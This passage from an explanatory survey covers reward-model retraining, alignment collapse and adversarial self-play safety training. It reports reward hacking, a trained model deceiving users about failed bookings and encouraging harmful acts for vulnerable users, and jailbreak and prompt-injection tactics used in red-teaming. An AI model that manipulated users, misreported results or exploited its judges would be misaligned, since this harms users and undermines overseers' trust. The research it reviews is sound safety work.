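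During training, a frozen copy of the starting model compares the learner's current stories in pairs, one criterion at a time. A new criterion joins every 100 steps and gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest so that the learner doesn't neglect them. In the standard alternative, the judge scores each story against the complete list of criteria from the start. The score kept rising with that fixed list, but GPT-5.2's preference for the learner over the starting model levelled off between 55 and 65 percent. With criteria added in stages, that preference reached about 75 percent by step 1,300, averaged over five runs. Human raters preferred the final learner's stories to the starting model's 70.5 percent of the time.

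Part of this advantage may come from comparing stories in pairs, which the standard method doesn't do. But the improvement lasted for more than a thousand steps with a self-judge whose parameters never changed, and the new criteria came on a set schedule, regardless of the learner's habits.

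## When retraining makes the reward model worse

In earlier cases where retraining failed, the labels were usually wrong or the learner trained for too long between rounds. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan argue that retraining can fail even when every new label is correct. The reward model learns only from the learner's replies, so the learner partly determines what the reward model will get right. Standard training ignores this influence, which results in what they call alignment collapse, where the learner exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the exploitative replies preserves the errors.

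### The learner moves first

In a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move and the follower responds to it. For example, a large company might set its price knowing that a smaller competitor will then set its own. The leader's best move is the one that works out best after the follower responds, which may not be the move that looks best beforehand.

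Gauthier and colleagues treat the learner as the leader and the reward model as the follower. The learner commits to a way of replying, and the developers then refit the reward model to labels of those replies. Other researchers assign the roles differently, and a later section covers trainers that act as leader. The game in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) has no reward model. Its leader writes a reply, and its follower reads that reply and tries to write a better one.

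### Splitting the gradient in two

Write θ for the learner's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the learner's usual objective, its average score minus the KL penalty. L(θ, φ) is the reward model's average error on the learner's replies. Retraining finds the φ with the smallest error, φ*(θ), which depends on how the learner replies. After retraining, the learner's objective is therefore

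F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

Since θ appears twice, the chain rule gives a total gradient with two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ*/dθ

∂J/∂θ is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The steering term is the product of how strongly the learner's score depends on the reward model's parameters and how far those parameters will move if the learner changes its replies.

To find that movement, Gauthier and colleagues use the fact that the error has zero slope in φ at the best fit. The slope has to stay at zero as θ changes, so

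H × dφ*/dθ + ∂²L/∂φ∂θ = 0, which gives dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to φ, and describes how sharply the error rises around the best fit.

The learner affects L only through how often it gives each reply, so the movement of φ* is a sum of contributions from individual replies. This makes it possible to fold the steering term into the reward. Following the total gradient is equivalent to ordinary training, with the usual KL penalty, on an effective reward:

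r̃(y) = r(y) + ḡ · I(y), where I(y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y)

- r(y) is the retrained reward model's score for reply y.
- ℓ(y) is the reward model's error on that reply, and ∇ℓ(y) is the gradient of this error with respect to φ.
- I(y) is the reply's influence, the direction and rate at which φ* would move if the reply had slightly more weight in the training data.
- ḡ is the gradient of the score with respect to φ, averaged over the learner's replies. It is the direction in which to move φ to raise the learner's average score fastest.

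The product ḡ · I(y) is therefore how much the learner's average score would change after retraining if the learner gave reply y a little more often.

### Chasing an error from reply to reply

Gauthier and colleagues expect a learner that trains on the effective reward to correct itself. When the learner gives an overrated reply more often, the resulting labels lower that reply's score, so the steering term reduces the effective reward for giving it.

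The correction is exact in one simple case, where the reward model trains on correct numerical ratings, minimises its squared error and can add a constant to all its scores. At the best fit, its errors on the learner's replies average zero, because otherwise a different constant would reduce the squared error. The learner's average score then equals its average true quality, so the learner can raise that score after retraining only by giving better replies. The steering term for each reply is the reply's true quality minus its score, so the effective reward equals the true quality.

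The three replies from the first section show what can happen when a learner ignores the steering term. In this example, their polish ratings are 1 (mediocre), 2 (good) and 3 (polished but wrong). The reward model can use only polish, and its score is a constant plus a slope times the polish rating. In each round, the developers refit it to unlimited correct ratings of the learner's current replies and discard the old ratings. The learner then moves to its optimum at β = 0.5.

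| Round | Score of Reply 1 (true quality 4) | Score of Reply 2 (true quality 7) | Score of Reply 3 (true quality 2) | The learner's most common reply | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 9.3 | Reply 3 (77%) | 3.14 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 2.0 | Reply 1 (over 99.9%) | 4.00 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | Reply 3 (89%) | 2.54 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 2.0 | Reply 1 (over 99.9%) | 4.00 |

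Each refit scores the learner's recent replies almost correctly but gives a badly wrong score to one that the learner rarely gives. The learner moves to that reply, and the next refit corrects its score by tilting the line the other way, which creates a new error at the opposite end. The mean true reward falls from its starting value of 5.45 and never recovers. A learner trained on the effective reward would give the good reply 99.7 percent of the time, for a mean of 6.99. Shorter rounds also help, because a learner that moves only slightly between refits settles at a mean of about 6.1.

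The cycle arises because the reward model has to fit three replies with one straight line. A reward model with a separate adjustable score for each reply would score all three correctly after the first refit, and the steering term would then be zero. Gauthier and colleagues describe a similar pattern in general terms, in which the learner has already moved to another overrated region by the time retraining has corrected the first.

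### Errors that no label reaches

The simpler of the two toy experiments produced a more persistent error. The learner outputs 50 numbers. Only the first three affect true quality, which peaks at 10 when each equals 2. The reward model is a weighted sum of all 50 numbers, so it can't represent a peak, and it starts with small random weights on the 47 irrelevant ones. Over 300 rounds, the standard learner put more and more into the irrelevant numbers, and true quality fell. A learner with a correction for steering ended close to the ideal.

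Correct labels failed to remove the random weights, and Gauthier and colleagues prove why for an idealised version of the experiment. Because large outputs are penalised, the learner's best output is always the reward model's list of weights multiplied by a constant. The reward model then trains only on that output, which can scale the weights up or down but can't change their proportions. This coadaptation makes the initial errors in the proportions permanent even though every label is correct, because the learner never produces an output that would expose them.

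In the other toy experiment, the reward model was a small neural network that trained for 4,000 rounds on the 50 most recent labels. The standard learner approached the target and then drifted away from it, while the corrected learner reached it. Two changes to the reward model also worked, without giving the learner any foresight. Widening its layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping every past label let the standard learner approach the optimum. Keeping only the latest 500 labels didn't reliably help. The benefit of keeping every label fits the AlpacaFarm results, where pooling the labels from all rounds worked best.

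A weakness of both toy comparisons is that the corrected learner had more information about the goal as well as more foresight. The correction used the true quality of the learner's output, which the standard learner received only indirectly, through its reward model.

### The test on Llama

Gauthier and colleagues then trained the small language model Llama-3.2-1B for 500 iterations. A frozen copy of the same model served as the oracle, the stand-in for true human preferences. Each iteration went as follows:

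1. The oracle writes a reference reply to a prompt, and the learner writes eight candidates.
2. The program picks one candidate. Standard training picks the one with the highest score from the reward model, while the two foresighted versions add a correction to the scores before picking.
3. The reward model trains on the oracle's preference between the chosen candidate and the reference reply.
4. The learner trains to make the chosen candidate more likely.

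Computing the exact steering term requires too much computation for a language model, so both corrections replace H⁻¹ with the identity matrix and account only for how training on a candidate would change that candidate's own score. One uses the oracle to measure how overrated each candidate is. The other, lookahead, estimates this from the reward model's latest update. A candidate counts as overrated if the update lowered its score relative to the reference reply. Lookahead's estimate had the same sign as the oracle's in about 93 percent of cases.

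Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained learners' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction with oracle preferences vs standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead vs standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 |
| Correction with oracle preferences vs lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 |

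The version that won 440 to 256 used the oracle's judgements of all eight candidates, while standard training used only its label for the chosen one. The lookahead result is the better test of foresight because it needed no extra judgements. Its lead is small, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029 (a two-sided test would give about 0.06), and each version was trained only once.

The oracle is also an odd substitute for human preferences, because it rated a reply by how probable the words were under the original Llama. Consulting it more often would therefore tend to keep the learner close to where it started, much as a KL penalty does. The published comparisons don't include the original Llama, so the version trained with oracle preferences may have won largely by changing less. In five of the ten sets of example answers in the paper, that version's answer was that it couldn't provide or find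 the information, including on two questions that the standard learner answered correctly. This caution probably helped, because the judge was instructed to punish confident falsehoods.

The learner and the reward model both changed during these runs, and the oracle supplied new labels throughout. The test questions came from a different dataset than the training prompts, so the results are some evidence of how the behaviour carried over, but not of the learner's goals.

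The theory also assumes that the reward model's error is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, so there is exactly one best response. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during a toy neural-network run, and it failed at all of them. Leaving out H⁻¹ barely changed the direction of the correction at those points (average cosine similarity 0.956). This is reassuring about the shortcut, but the theory doesn't guarantee either formula there.

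### What foresight aims at

In the exact case above, the steering term replaces the reward model's score with the judge's rating, which equals the true quality only if the judge is correct. If the judge rates the polished but wrong reply at 9, a learner with foresight gives that reply 52.6 percent of the time at β = 0.5, the same as with a frozen reward model that makes the same mistake. If the judge compares replies instead of rating them, even the exact match with the judge no longer holds in general, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

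F(θ) measures the learner's score under the retrained reward model and has no term for true quality. Gauthier and colleagues note that a reply earns a bonus when it pushes the reward model towards overrating that reply. Their practical corrections are safer because they penalise any reply that seems overrated. A learner that simply became good at predicting its own retraining would not face that penalty.

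Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate such a learner with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. Being a banker yields a reward of 10 and being a doctor a reward of 1, and the child adopts whichever goal the parent names. If both parents would give the same answer, the child learns something about the world by asking. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who knows this can pick its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and it will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. They show that an agent in a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss under every goal it is considering to influence which one it ends up with.

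An agent can still manipulate its goal even if it can't make any one goal more likely on average. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin flip decides which colour the agent plays, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the opponent's colour to win. Each colour is still equally likely to be the one it wants to win, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. They therefore want the goal to depend only on facts outside the agent's control.

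### Changing the people who judge

A chatbot can influence human preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change in response to the system that serves them. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates this at first and rates it −100, but it converts him, and from then on he rates it +100. A system that maximises his ratings as they come in will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

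Freezing the reward on Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he wasn't already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded them. If he was, the system will keep him believing in conspiracy theories and win him back if he loses interest. Retraining might not fix this, because Bob would say he likes what he is getting.

Shortening the learner's planning horizon is also only a partial solution. It removes the incentive to convert Bob, but a system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which a system that plans further ahead would avoid because clickbait erodes users' trust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what the system should maximise, and all of them either risk undesirable influence or are so cautious that the best policy is often to do nothing. In *MONA* (2025), the learner considers only the immediate reward for each action, while the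 trainer thinks further ahead and sets that reward by approving or disapproving of the action. This method applies to the steps within one task, not to rounds of retraining.

Those arguments concern ideal learners, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a real one in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The users rated the learner's latest replies at each iteration, but their standards stayed fixed. Within a few iterations, the learner was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. In a therapy setting where only 2 percent of users would reward harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else.

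This required very little foresight. Conversations lasted one or two steps, and trials with up to ten steps produced no significant increase in harm, though Williams and colleagues attribute that to unstable training. Most of the harm came from the learner exploiting what users already rewarded. The exception was a setting where users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who tried it a good experience, which raised their later ratings, and the learner began leaving out the risks. This setting comes closest to steering the judge, but Williams and colleagues admit it is unrealistic.

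Adding a second judge helped only in some settings. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the learner stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but improved the learner's scores on safety tests. The learned behaviour also carried over to related situations and often to the other settings, so the learner wasn't just repeating memorised replies. No real people took part, so we can't tell from this experiment how many users would reward such treatment.

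A learner can also change its trainer by attracting different users, even if nobody changes their mind. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats more likely to choose Claude. They then trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback, one from a 90 percent Democratic audience and the other from a 90 percent Republican audience. On new survey questions that divide the parties, the two copies of Mistral-7B chose different answers 12 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 41 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of this may be random variation, because the study didn't include pairs trained on the same feedback, but the average difference matched the audiences' politics in every run.

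The Qwen copies still differed on about 40 percent of questions, or 34 percent with different wording, in policy areas that the researchers had left out of training, which is some evidence of a broader change in values. If each model then attracts more of the users it agrees with, its feedback becomes more one-sided, as happened when Törnberg and colleagues simulated repeated rounds of choice and training. Drawing both copies' feedback from the whole population, so that the learner no longer affects who judges it, reduced the disagreement from 32 to 4 percent in a single set of runs with a smaller Qwen model.

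### When a frozen reward model is safer

All these loops rely on the newest feedback being worth having. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) studies tasks where it isn't, because part of the reward signal is faulty. In the robot-arm task Reacher, for example, holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps earns a bonus of 50 unrelated to reaching the target. In the grid world Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes worthless rocks give ten times as much reward as diamonds.

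Opryshko and colleagues first trained a reward model on experience without the faulty rewards. For the grid worlds, this experience came from versions with the fault removed. For the simulated robots, it came from random movement, which hardly ever triggers the bonus. If the reward model had kept training on whatever rewards came in, they argue, it would have learned to predict the bonus. They therefore froze it and continued training only the learner, with no new information about the goal. They then measured performance in the task with the fault present.

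Training with the frozen reward model worked as well as training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Ordinary learners, which trained on the incoming rewards, exploited the faults in them. In the robot tasks, learners that were frozen along with the reward model did much worse than learners that kept training.

The two failures occurred where the early experience hadn't captured the goal. In Absent Supervisor, the shortest route crosses a forbidden square. The true goal is to avoid the square at all times, but the learner loses points for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present in the early experience but only half the time later. With the frozen reward model, nine of the ten learners did worse than the worst learner trained on the true reward. In Tomato Watering, where stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the learner's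 apparent reward rose while its true performance fell. Even in Ant, one of the five successes, one learner in ten exploited errors in the frozen reward model until its true performance collapsed.

Opryshko and colleagues' main method lets the reward model keep learning but screens what it learns from. When a reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the method simulates two futures for the learner, one with training on the new experience and one without. It scores both with the current reward model and the learner's current estimates of long-term value, and discards the experience if training on it gives the lower score. The method matched training on the true reward in all seven tasks, although Tomato Watering needed a simulation that the bucket couldn't distort. In the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

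This method also predicts how training will change the learner, but it evaluates the result with the current reward model, whereas F(θ) uses the future one. Using the current model gives the learner no reason to favor a bonus that would corrupt that model, or to give up a mistake the model already contains. In Opryshko and colleagues' example of the CoastRunners boat race, the screening will let the boat keep circling if the reward model has already learned to value the targets along the course.

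## Attacker and defender models trained against each other

In Gauthier and colleagues' simpler toy experiment, errors in the reward model lasted because the learner never produced an output that would expose them. Similarly, a chatbot can go through safety training, refuse every harmful request in its training data, and still comply with one worded differently. Developers can't correct this with a label until somebody finds the wording, so they use people or models, called attackers, to search for such wordings. The chatbot, called the defender, is the learner. Its trainer consists of the attacker, which chooses the prompts, and a judge, which scores the replies.

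### Attacking first and patching later

In the older method, developers freeze the chatbot while attackers look for prompts that get harmful replies. The developers then train the chatbot to handle those prompts, freeze the new version and start again. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that this makes each side overfit to an outdated opponent. The attacker can keep earning its full reward by repeating the first trick that works, because the frozen chatbot never learns to resist it. The chatbot is then trained only on a fixed set of attacks, and the next attacker won't be limited to those.

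Liu and colleagues showed the attacker's side of this by training an attacker against a fixed defender. GPT-4o sorted about 250 of the attacker's attempts into 35 known tactics, and 86.3 percent used the same one, placing the request in a detailed scenario. When the defender trained at the same time, no tactic made up more than 30 percent of attempts. *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), likewise found that attackers trained alone improved mainly against the defender they had trained on and did worse against others.

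### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' alternative, Self-RedTeam, trains a single language model to attack and defend at the same time. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, from a public dataset called WildJailbreak.
2. The model, with instructions to attack, rewrites half of each kind. It disguises the harmful requests and makes the harmless ones look suspicious.
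3. The same model, with instructions to defend, replies to all the prompts. It can't read the attacker's reasoning.
4. WildGuard, a frozen judge with 7 billion parameters, labels whether each prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
5. The model trains on the rewards from both roles.

The defender earns one reward for a harmless reply and another for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. It loses the same amounts when it fails. The attacker gets the opposite rewards, which makes the game zero-sum. The game includes harmless prompts so that the defender can't win by refusing everything. Smaller rewards outside the zero-sum game encourage both roles to use the right format, and the attacker to preserve the original request's intent.

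One set of parameters can learn these opposite goals because the instructions specify the model's role. Liu and colleagues also found it critical to compare each reward only with others from the same role. The model's behavior in both roles changes throughout training, so the defender keeps getting new prompts, but the trainer, WildGuard, is frozen and learns nothing new about what counts as harm.

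### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy, the defender replies safely to every prompt. The proof uses a simplified reward of −1 for a harmful reply, 0 for a refusal, and between 0 and 1 for any other safe reply. The defender is trained to raise this reward and the attacker to lower it.

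At equilibrium, the defender never gives a harmful reply. If it gave one to some prompt, an attacker could send only that prompt, and the defender would get −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender would get −1 against it too. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, and the pair would not be an equilibrium.

This guarantee covers only what the judge considers safe, and it requires that the attacker be free to send any prompt. Liu and colleagues treat their additional rewards as restrictions on the players, so the guarantee then covers only attackers that respect them. The proof also assumes a fixed reply to each prompt, whereas chatbots normally sample their replies. With sampling, the same reasoning shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least 0. A defender that gave an excellent reply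 half the time and a harmful one the other half would meet that standard. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium.

### Results for five models

Liu and colleagues trained five models and tested them on 14 benchmarks, 11 with fixed prompts and three that build new attacks for each defender. For comparison, they trained other copies only as defenders, on a fixed set of prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply on two of the benchmarks. One uses disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and the other, DAN, asks the chatbot to play a character without restrictions.

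| Model | WildJailbreak, before | Fixed prompts | Self-play | DAN, before | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 51.7% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 54.0% | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with refusals removed | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 93.7% | 45.2% | 39.6% |

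The improvement of "up to 95%" reported in the abstract appears to refer to Llama-3.1-8B on plain harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3 to 0.3 percent. The model already refused most of these requests before training, and its rate on disguised ones was still 21.4 percent afterward. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the Qwen models 62 to 80 percent of the time after training, down from 76 to 88 percent.

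Self-play clearly beat the fixed prompts on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. It made almost no difference on DAN, except for the Llama model with its refusals removed. The models in these comparisons also trained on ordinary chat data to preserve their conversational ability. Without that data, self-play beat the fixed prompts on DAN for all three Qwen models, but their chat quality fell sharply.

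The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an adapting attacker. The copies trained on fixed prompts apparently received undisguised requests, and self-play generated 50 percent more training examples. A fairer control would use the same number of disguised prompts from an attacker that doesn't learn.

Self-play attackers also wrote prompts that were 17.80 percent more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained alone. Most of this gap probably comes from the lone attacker becoming repetitive, since self-play raised diversity by only about 4 percent over the untrained model's attacks.

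### Separate models with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGame, a method that trains the attacker and defender as separate models instead of sharing parameters between them. It also avoids zero-sum rewards.

They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is unsafe as a defender. Sharing parameters can also make the attacker too cautious. In Self-RedTeam, Llama refused about 25 percent of the time when asked to write an attack, although the Qwen models almost never refused. Liu and colleagues reply that a single model needs less memory and learns to find its own blind spots, and that the Llama defender became safer despite the refusals.

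Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum rewards because anything bad for the defender is good for the attacker, so the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish. This objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam's actual rewards, because gibberish in reply to a harmless prompt is not harmful and presumably not a refusal, so the defender would win that round. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which describes another self-play method, argues instead that zero-sum scoring stabilises training because the two sides can't both improve their scores at once.

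In AdvGame, the attacker is trained to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. It writes two prompts for each original request, and the defender writes two replies to each prompt. A frozen judge then compares the replies. For a harmless request it picks the more helpful reply, and for a harmful one it picks a deflection, which engages with the user and offers safe, related information. For the attacker, the better prompt is the one that gets the opposite kind of reply. Paulus and colleagues train both models directly on these comparisons because they expect them to be harder to exploit than scores.

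Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, using GPT-4o to judge whether replies were harmful. Lower is better in the first three rows of the table and higher in the last two.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
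| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Harmful replies, DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Usefulness score, Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam on most tests and kept the models useful. But separate models and different goals explain only part of its lead. A version of AdvGame with both features that used scores instead of comparisons still had a rate of 14.9 percent on HarmBench with Qwen, close to Self-RedTeam's 16.8 percent.

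In AdvGame, too, most of the improvement over the original model came without an adapting attacker. When Paulus and colleagues used an attacker that learned only to use the right format, Qwen's rate of harmful replies was 5.1 percent on HarmBench, 16.6 percent on WildJailbreak and 15.0 percent on DAN. Fully training the attacker lowered all three rates. Judging each reply separately worsened the results more than limiting the attacker's training did, with rates of 14.1, 30.8 and 20.7 percent. So did generating the training examples with the latest models instead of a running average of recent versions, which raised the HarmBench rate to 19.9 percent.

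In theory, AdvGame also has a Nash equilibrium, and it is unique. Because of its KL penalty, each prompt has a single best distribution over replies, given by the same formula as in the example with three replies. The attacker affects which prompts the defender trains on, but not this distribution. Harmful replies remain possible at equilibrium because every reply the reference model could give keeps some probability. If a safe and a harmful reply start out equally likely, then at AdvGame's β of 0.1 the harmful one keeps a share of about 0.005 percent if it scores one point lower, but nearly 5 percent if it scores 0.3 lower. The ideal defender also has information about whether the original request was harmful, which a real one has to infer from the disguised prompt.

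### Cycling, forgetting and giving up

Suppose an attacker has two disguises, and a defender that learns to detect one stops detecting the other. The attacker uses the first disguise until the defender learns to detect it, then switches to the second, and switches back once the defender has adapted again. Averaged over the whole run, the defender detects each disguise half the time, which is the equilibrium. But developers usually release the final version, which here always detects one disguise and never detects the other. Cai and colleagues distinguish between the average and the final version for training algorithms in general. Some algorithms are proven to approach an equilibrium when all versions are averaged, and others are proven to approach one in the final version.

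Researchers can test for forgetting by matching each saved attacker against defenders from other stages of training. Wallace and colleagues did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to take control of an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email or web page. During training, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Later attackers nearly always did better against every saved defender, so they hadn't just been cycling through old strategies.

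One side can also stop learning because it always loses. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Their algorithm learns by comparing several attempts at the same task. If an attack works 1 percent of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail 92 percent of the time, leaving no successful attack to learn from. The defender learns little from failed attacks either. The researchers therefore trained the attacker alone first. The average rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak was 21.8 percent with this step and 32.1 percent without it, though the three runs varied widely.

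Training both sides doesn't always keep the attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a few ways of framing requests even though its defender was changing, and two methods for varying its word choice didn't solve the problem. They suspect this narrowing is why about a quarter of DAN prompts still worked on their defenders. Wallace and colleagues often saw the same narrowing with a single defender. They had more success with a group of defenders with different weaknesses, because the attacker had to probe each one. In a related approach, an adversary chooses whole training environments, not just prompts.

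### A changing opponent and a frozen judge

The attacker is rewarded only for failures that the judge recognises. If the judge labels a certain kind of harmful reply as safe, the attacker gets no reward for provoking it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so further play between them will not correct the mistake. If the judge labels some harmless replies as harmful, further play makes the problem worse, because the attacker is rewarded for provoking more of them and the defender learns to avoid them.

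Learners can exploit fixed judges here, as they could in mathematics and counselling. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the defender no reward for switching to a non-Latin script in reply to an English request, because this was an easy way to evade the judge. When Paulus and colleagues used a judge that scored replies separately, the rewards looked better but the defender was less safe. Rewards were also higher with a 7-billion-parameter judge than with a 32-billion-parameter one, which they regard as a possible sign of exploitation.

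Liu and colleagues offer evidence that Self-RedTeam's gains weren't specific to WildGuard. Training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, further improved eight of 11 safety measures, and fewer attacks succeeded after self-play when other judges scored the replies. But they report that the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B on DAN fell from 39.0 to 22.2 percent, whereas Paulus and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the judge, measured 36.3 percent both before and after. Paulus and colleagues may have tested a different version of the trained model, but the different judge could also explain much of the gap. Labeling the same replies with both judges would show whether it does.

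Some prompt injection tasks avoid the problem because a program can check the outcome, such as whether the defender revealed a secret PIN. Deciding whether a reply about chemistry or medicine is harmful usually takes more judgement.

### Aversion to harm or to suspicious prompts

A defender with a general aversion to harm would refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, whatever their style. One that had learned to recognise a family of attacks would refuse harmless requests that resembled them and comply with harmful ones that didn't. AdvGame's Llama defender made both mistakes. It gave harmful replies to only 6.4 percent of WildJailbreak's disguised requests but to 42.0 percent of DAN's, and it stopped answering about 30 percent of harmless requests written like attacks. It was slightly more willing than before to answer plain harmless questions containing alarming words, so it had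 apparently become warier of the structure of attacks than of their vocabulary. Paulus and colleagues attribute the problem to the Llama attacker covering too few kinds of prompt.

The Qwen defender generalised better. Its rate on DAN fell from 36.3 to 10.3 percent, and attacks that another model rewrote specifically for it succeeded 7.2 percent of the time, down from 45.0. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately trained only against readable prompts, but the success rate of attacks using meaningless strings of characters also fell, from 61.6 to 25.3 percent.

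Wallace and colleagues ran a broader test with GPT-5.6, an OpenAI production model. They trained it on attacks from GPT-Red, an attacker that had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so this stage resembled the older sequence with a much stronger attacker. They used the weaker half of a set of attacks for training and the stronger half for testing, and kept some scenarios, including all agentic coding tasks, out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests. When GPT-Red attacked it directly in another unfamiliar setting, fewer than 4 percent of attempts succeeded.

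That is good evidence of resistance beyond the training prompts, but resisting prompt injection mostly means knowing whose instructions to follow. An agent could ignore every instruction in an email and still carry out a harmful request from its user. All these tests also include an attack that the defender can notice. A better test of the defender's values would be an ordinary task whose easiest solution harms someone, such as cutting a clinic's costs by dropping the patients who miss appointments. That prompt contains no attack, so a defender that had learned only to spot attacks would have nothing to detect.

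## Training situations chosen by an adversary

A defender that refuses a disguised harmful request may be averse to harm or only to disguises, and researchers can rarely tell which from its replies. Goals are easier to tell apart in simple games, where researchers can put the intended goal in one place and the most likely wrong goal in another, then see where the learner goes.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a learner on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the learner still ran to the end and often missed the coin. It could still get through levels but was pursuing a different goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. DeepMind (2022) describes a learner that was supposed to visit spheres in the correct order and trained alongside an expert that did so.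 When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the learner followed it and collected repeated penalties.

The reward was correct in both games, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this failure from goal misspecification, in which the goal developers give a model is itself an imperfect proxy. Fixing the reward doesn't help here, because the learner can't tell from the training situations which of two goals the reward is for.

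### The mouse and the cheese

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) tests whether an adversary that picks the training situations can prevent goal misgeneralization. In the main example, Cheese in the Corner, a mouse has 128 steps to reach a piece of cheese in a 13-by-13 maze with randomly placed walls. The reward for reaching the cheese starts at 1 and shrinks slightly with each step, so cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.98. In ordinary training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" and "find the cheese" earn nearly the same reward.

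A level is one particular maze, including the positions of the mouse and the cheese. A level is distinguishing if a learner could pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly at the right one. Levels are usually distinguishing unless the cheese is in the corner, where every shortest route to the corner is also a shortest route to the cheese. The share of distinguishing levels in ordinary training is α.

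Regret measures how much reward a learner misses on a level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

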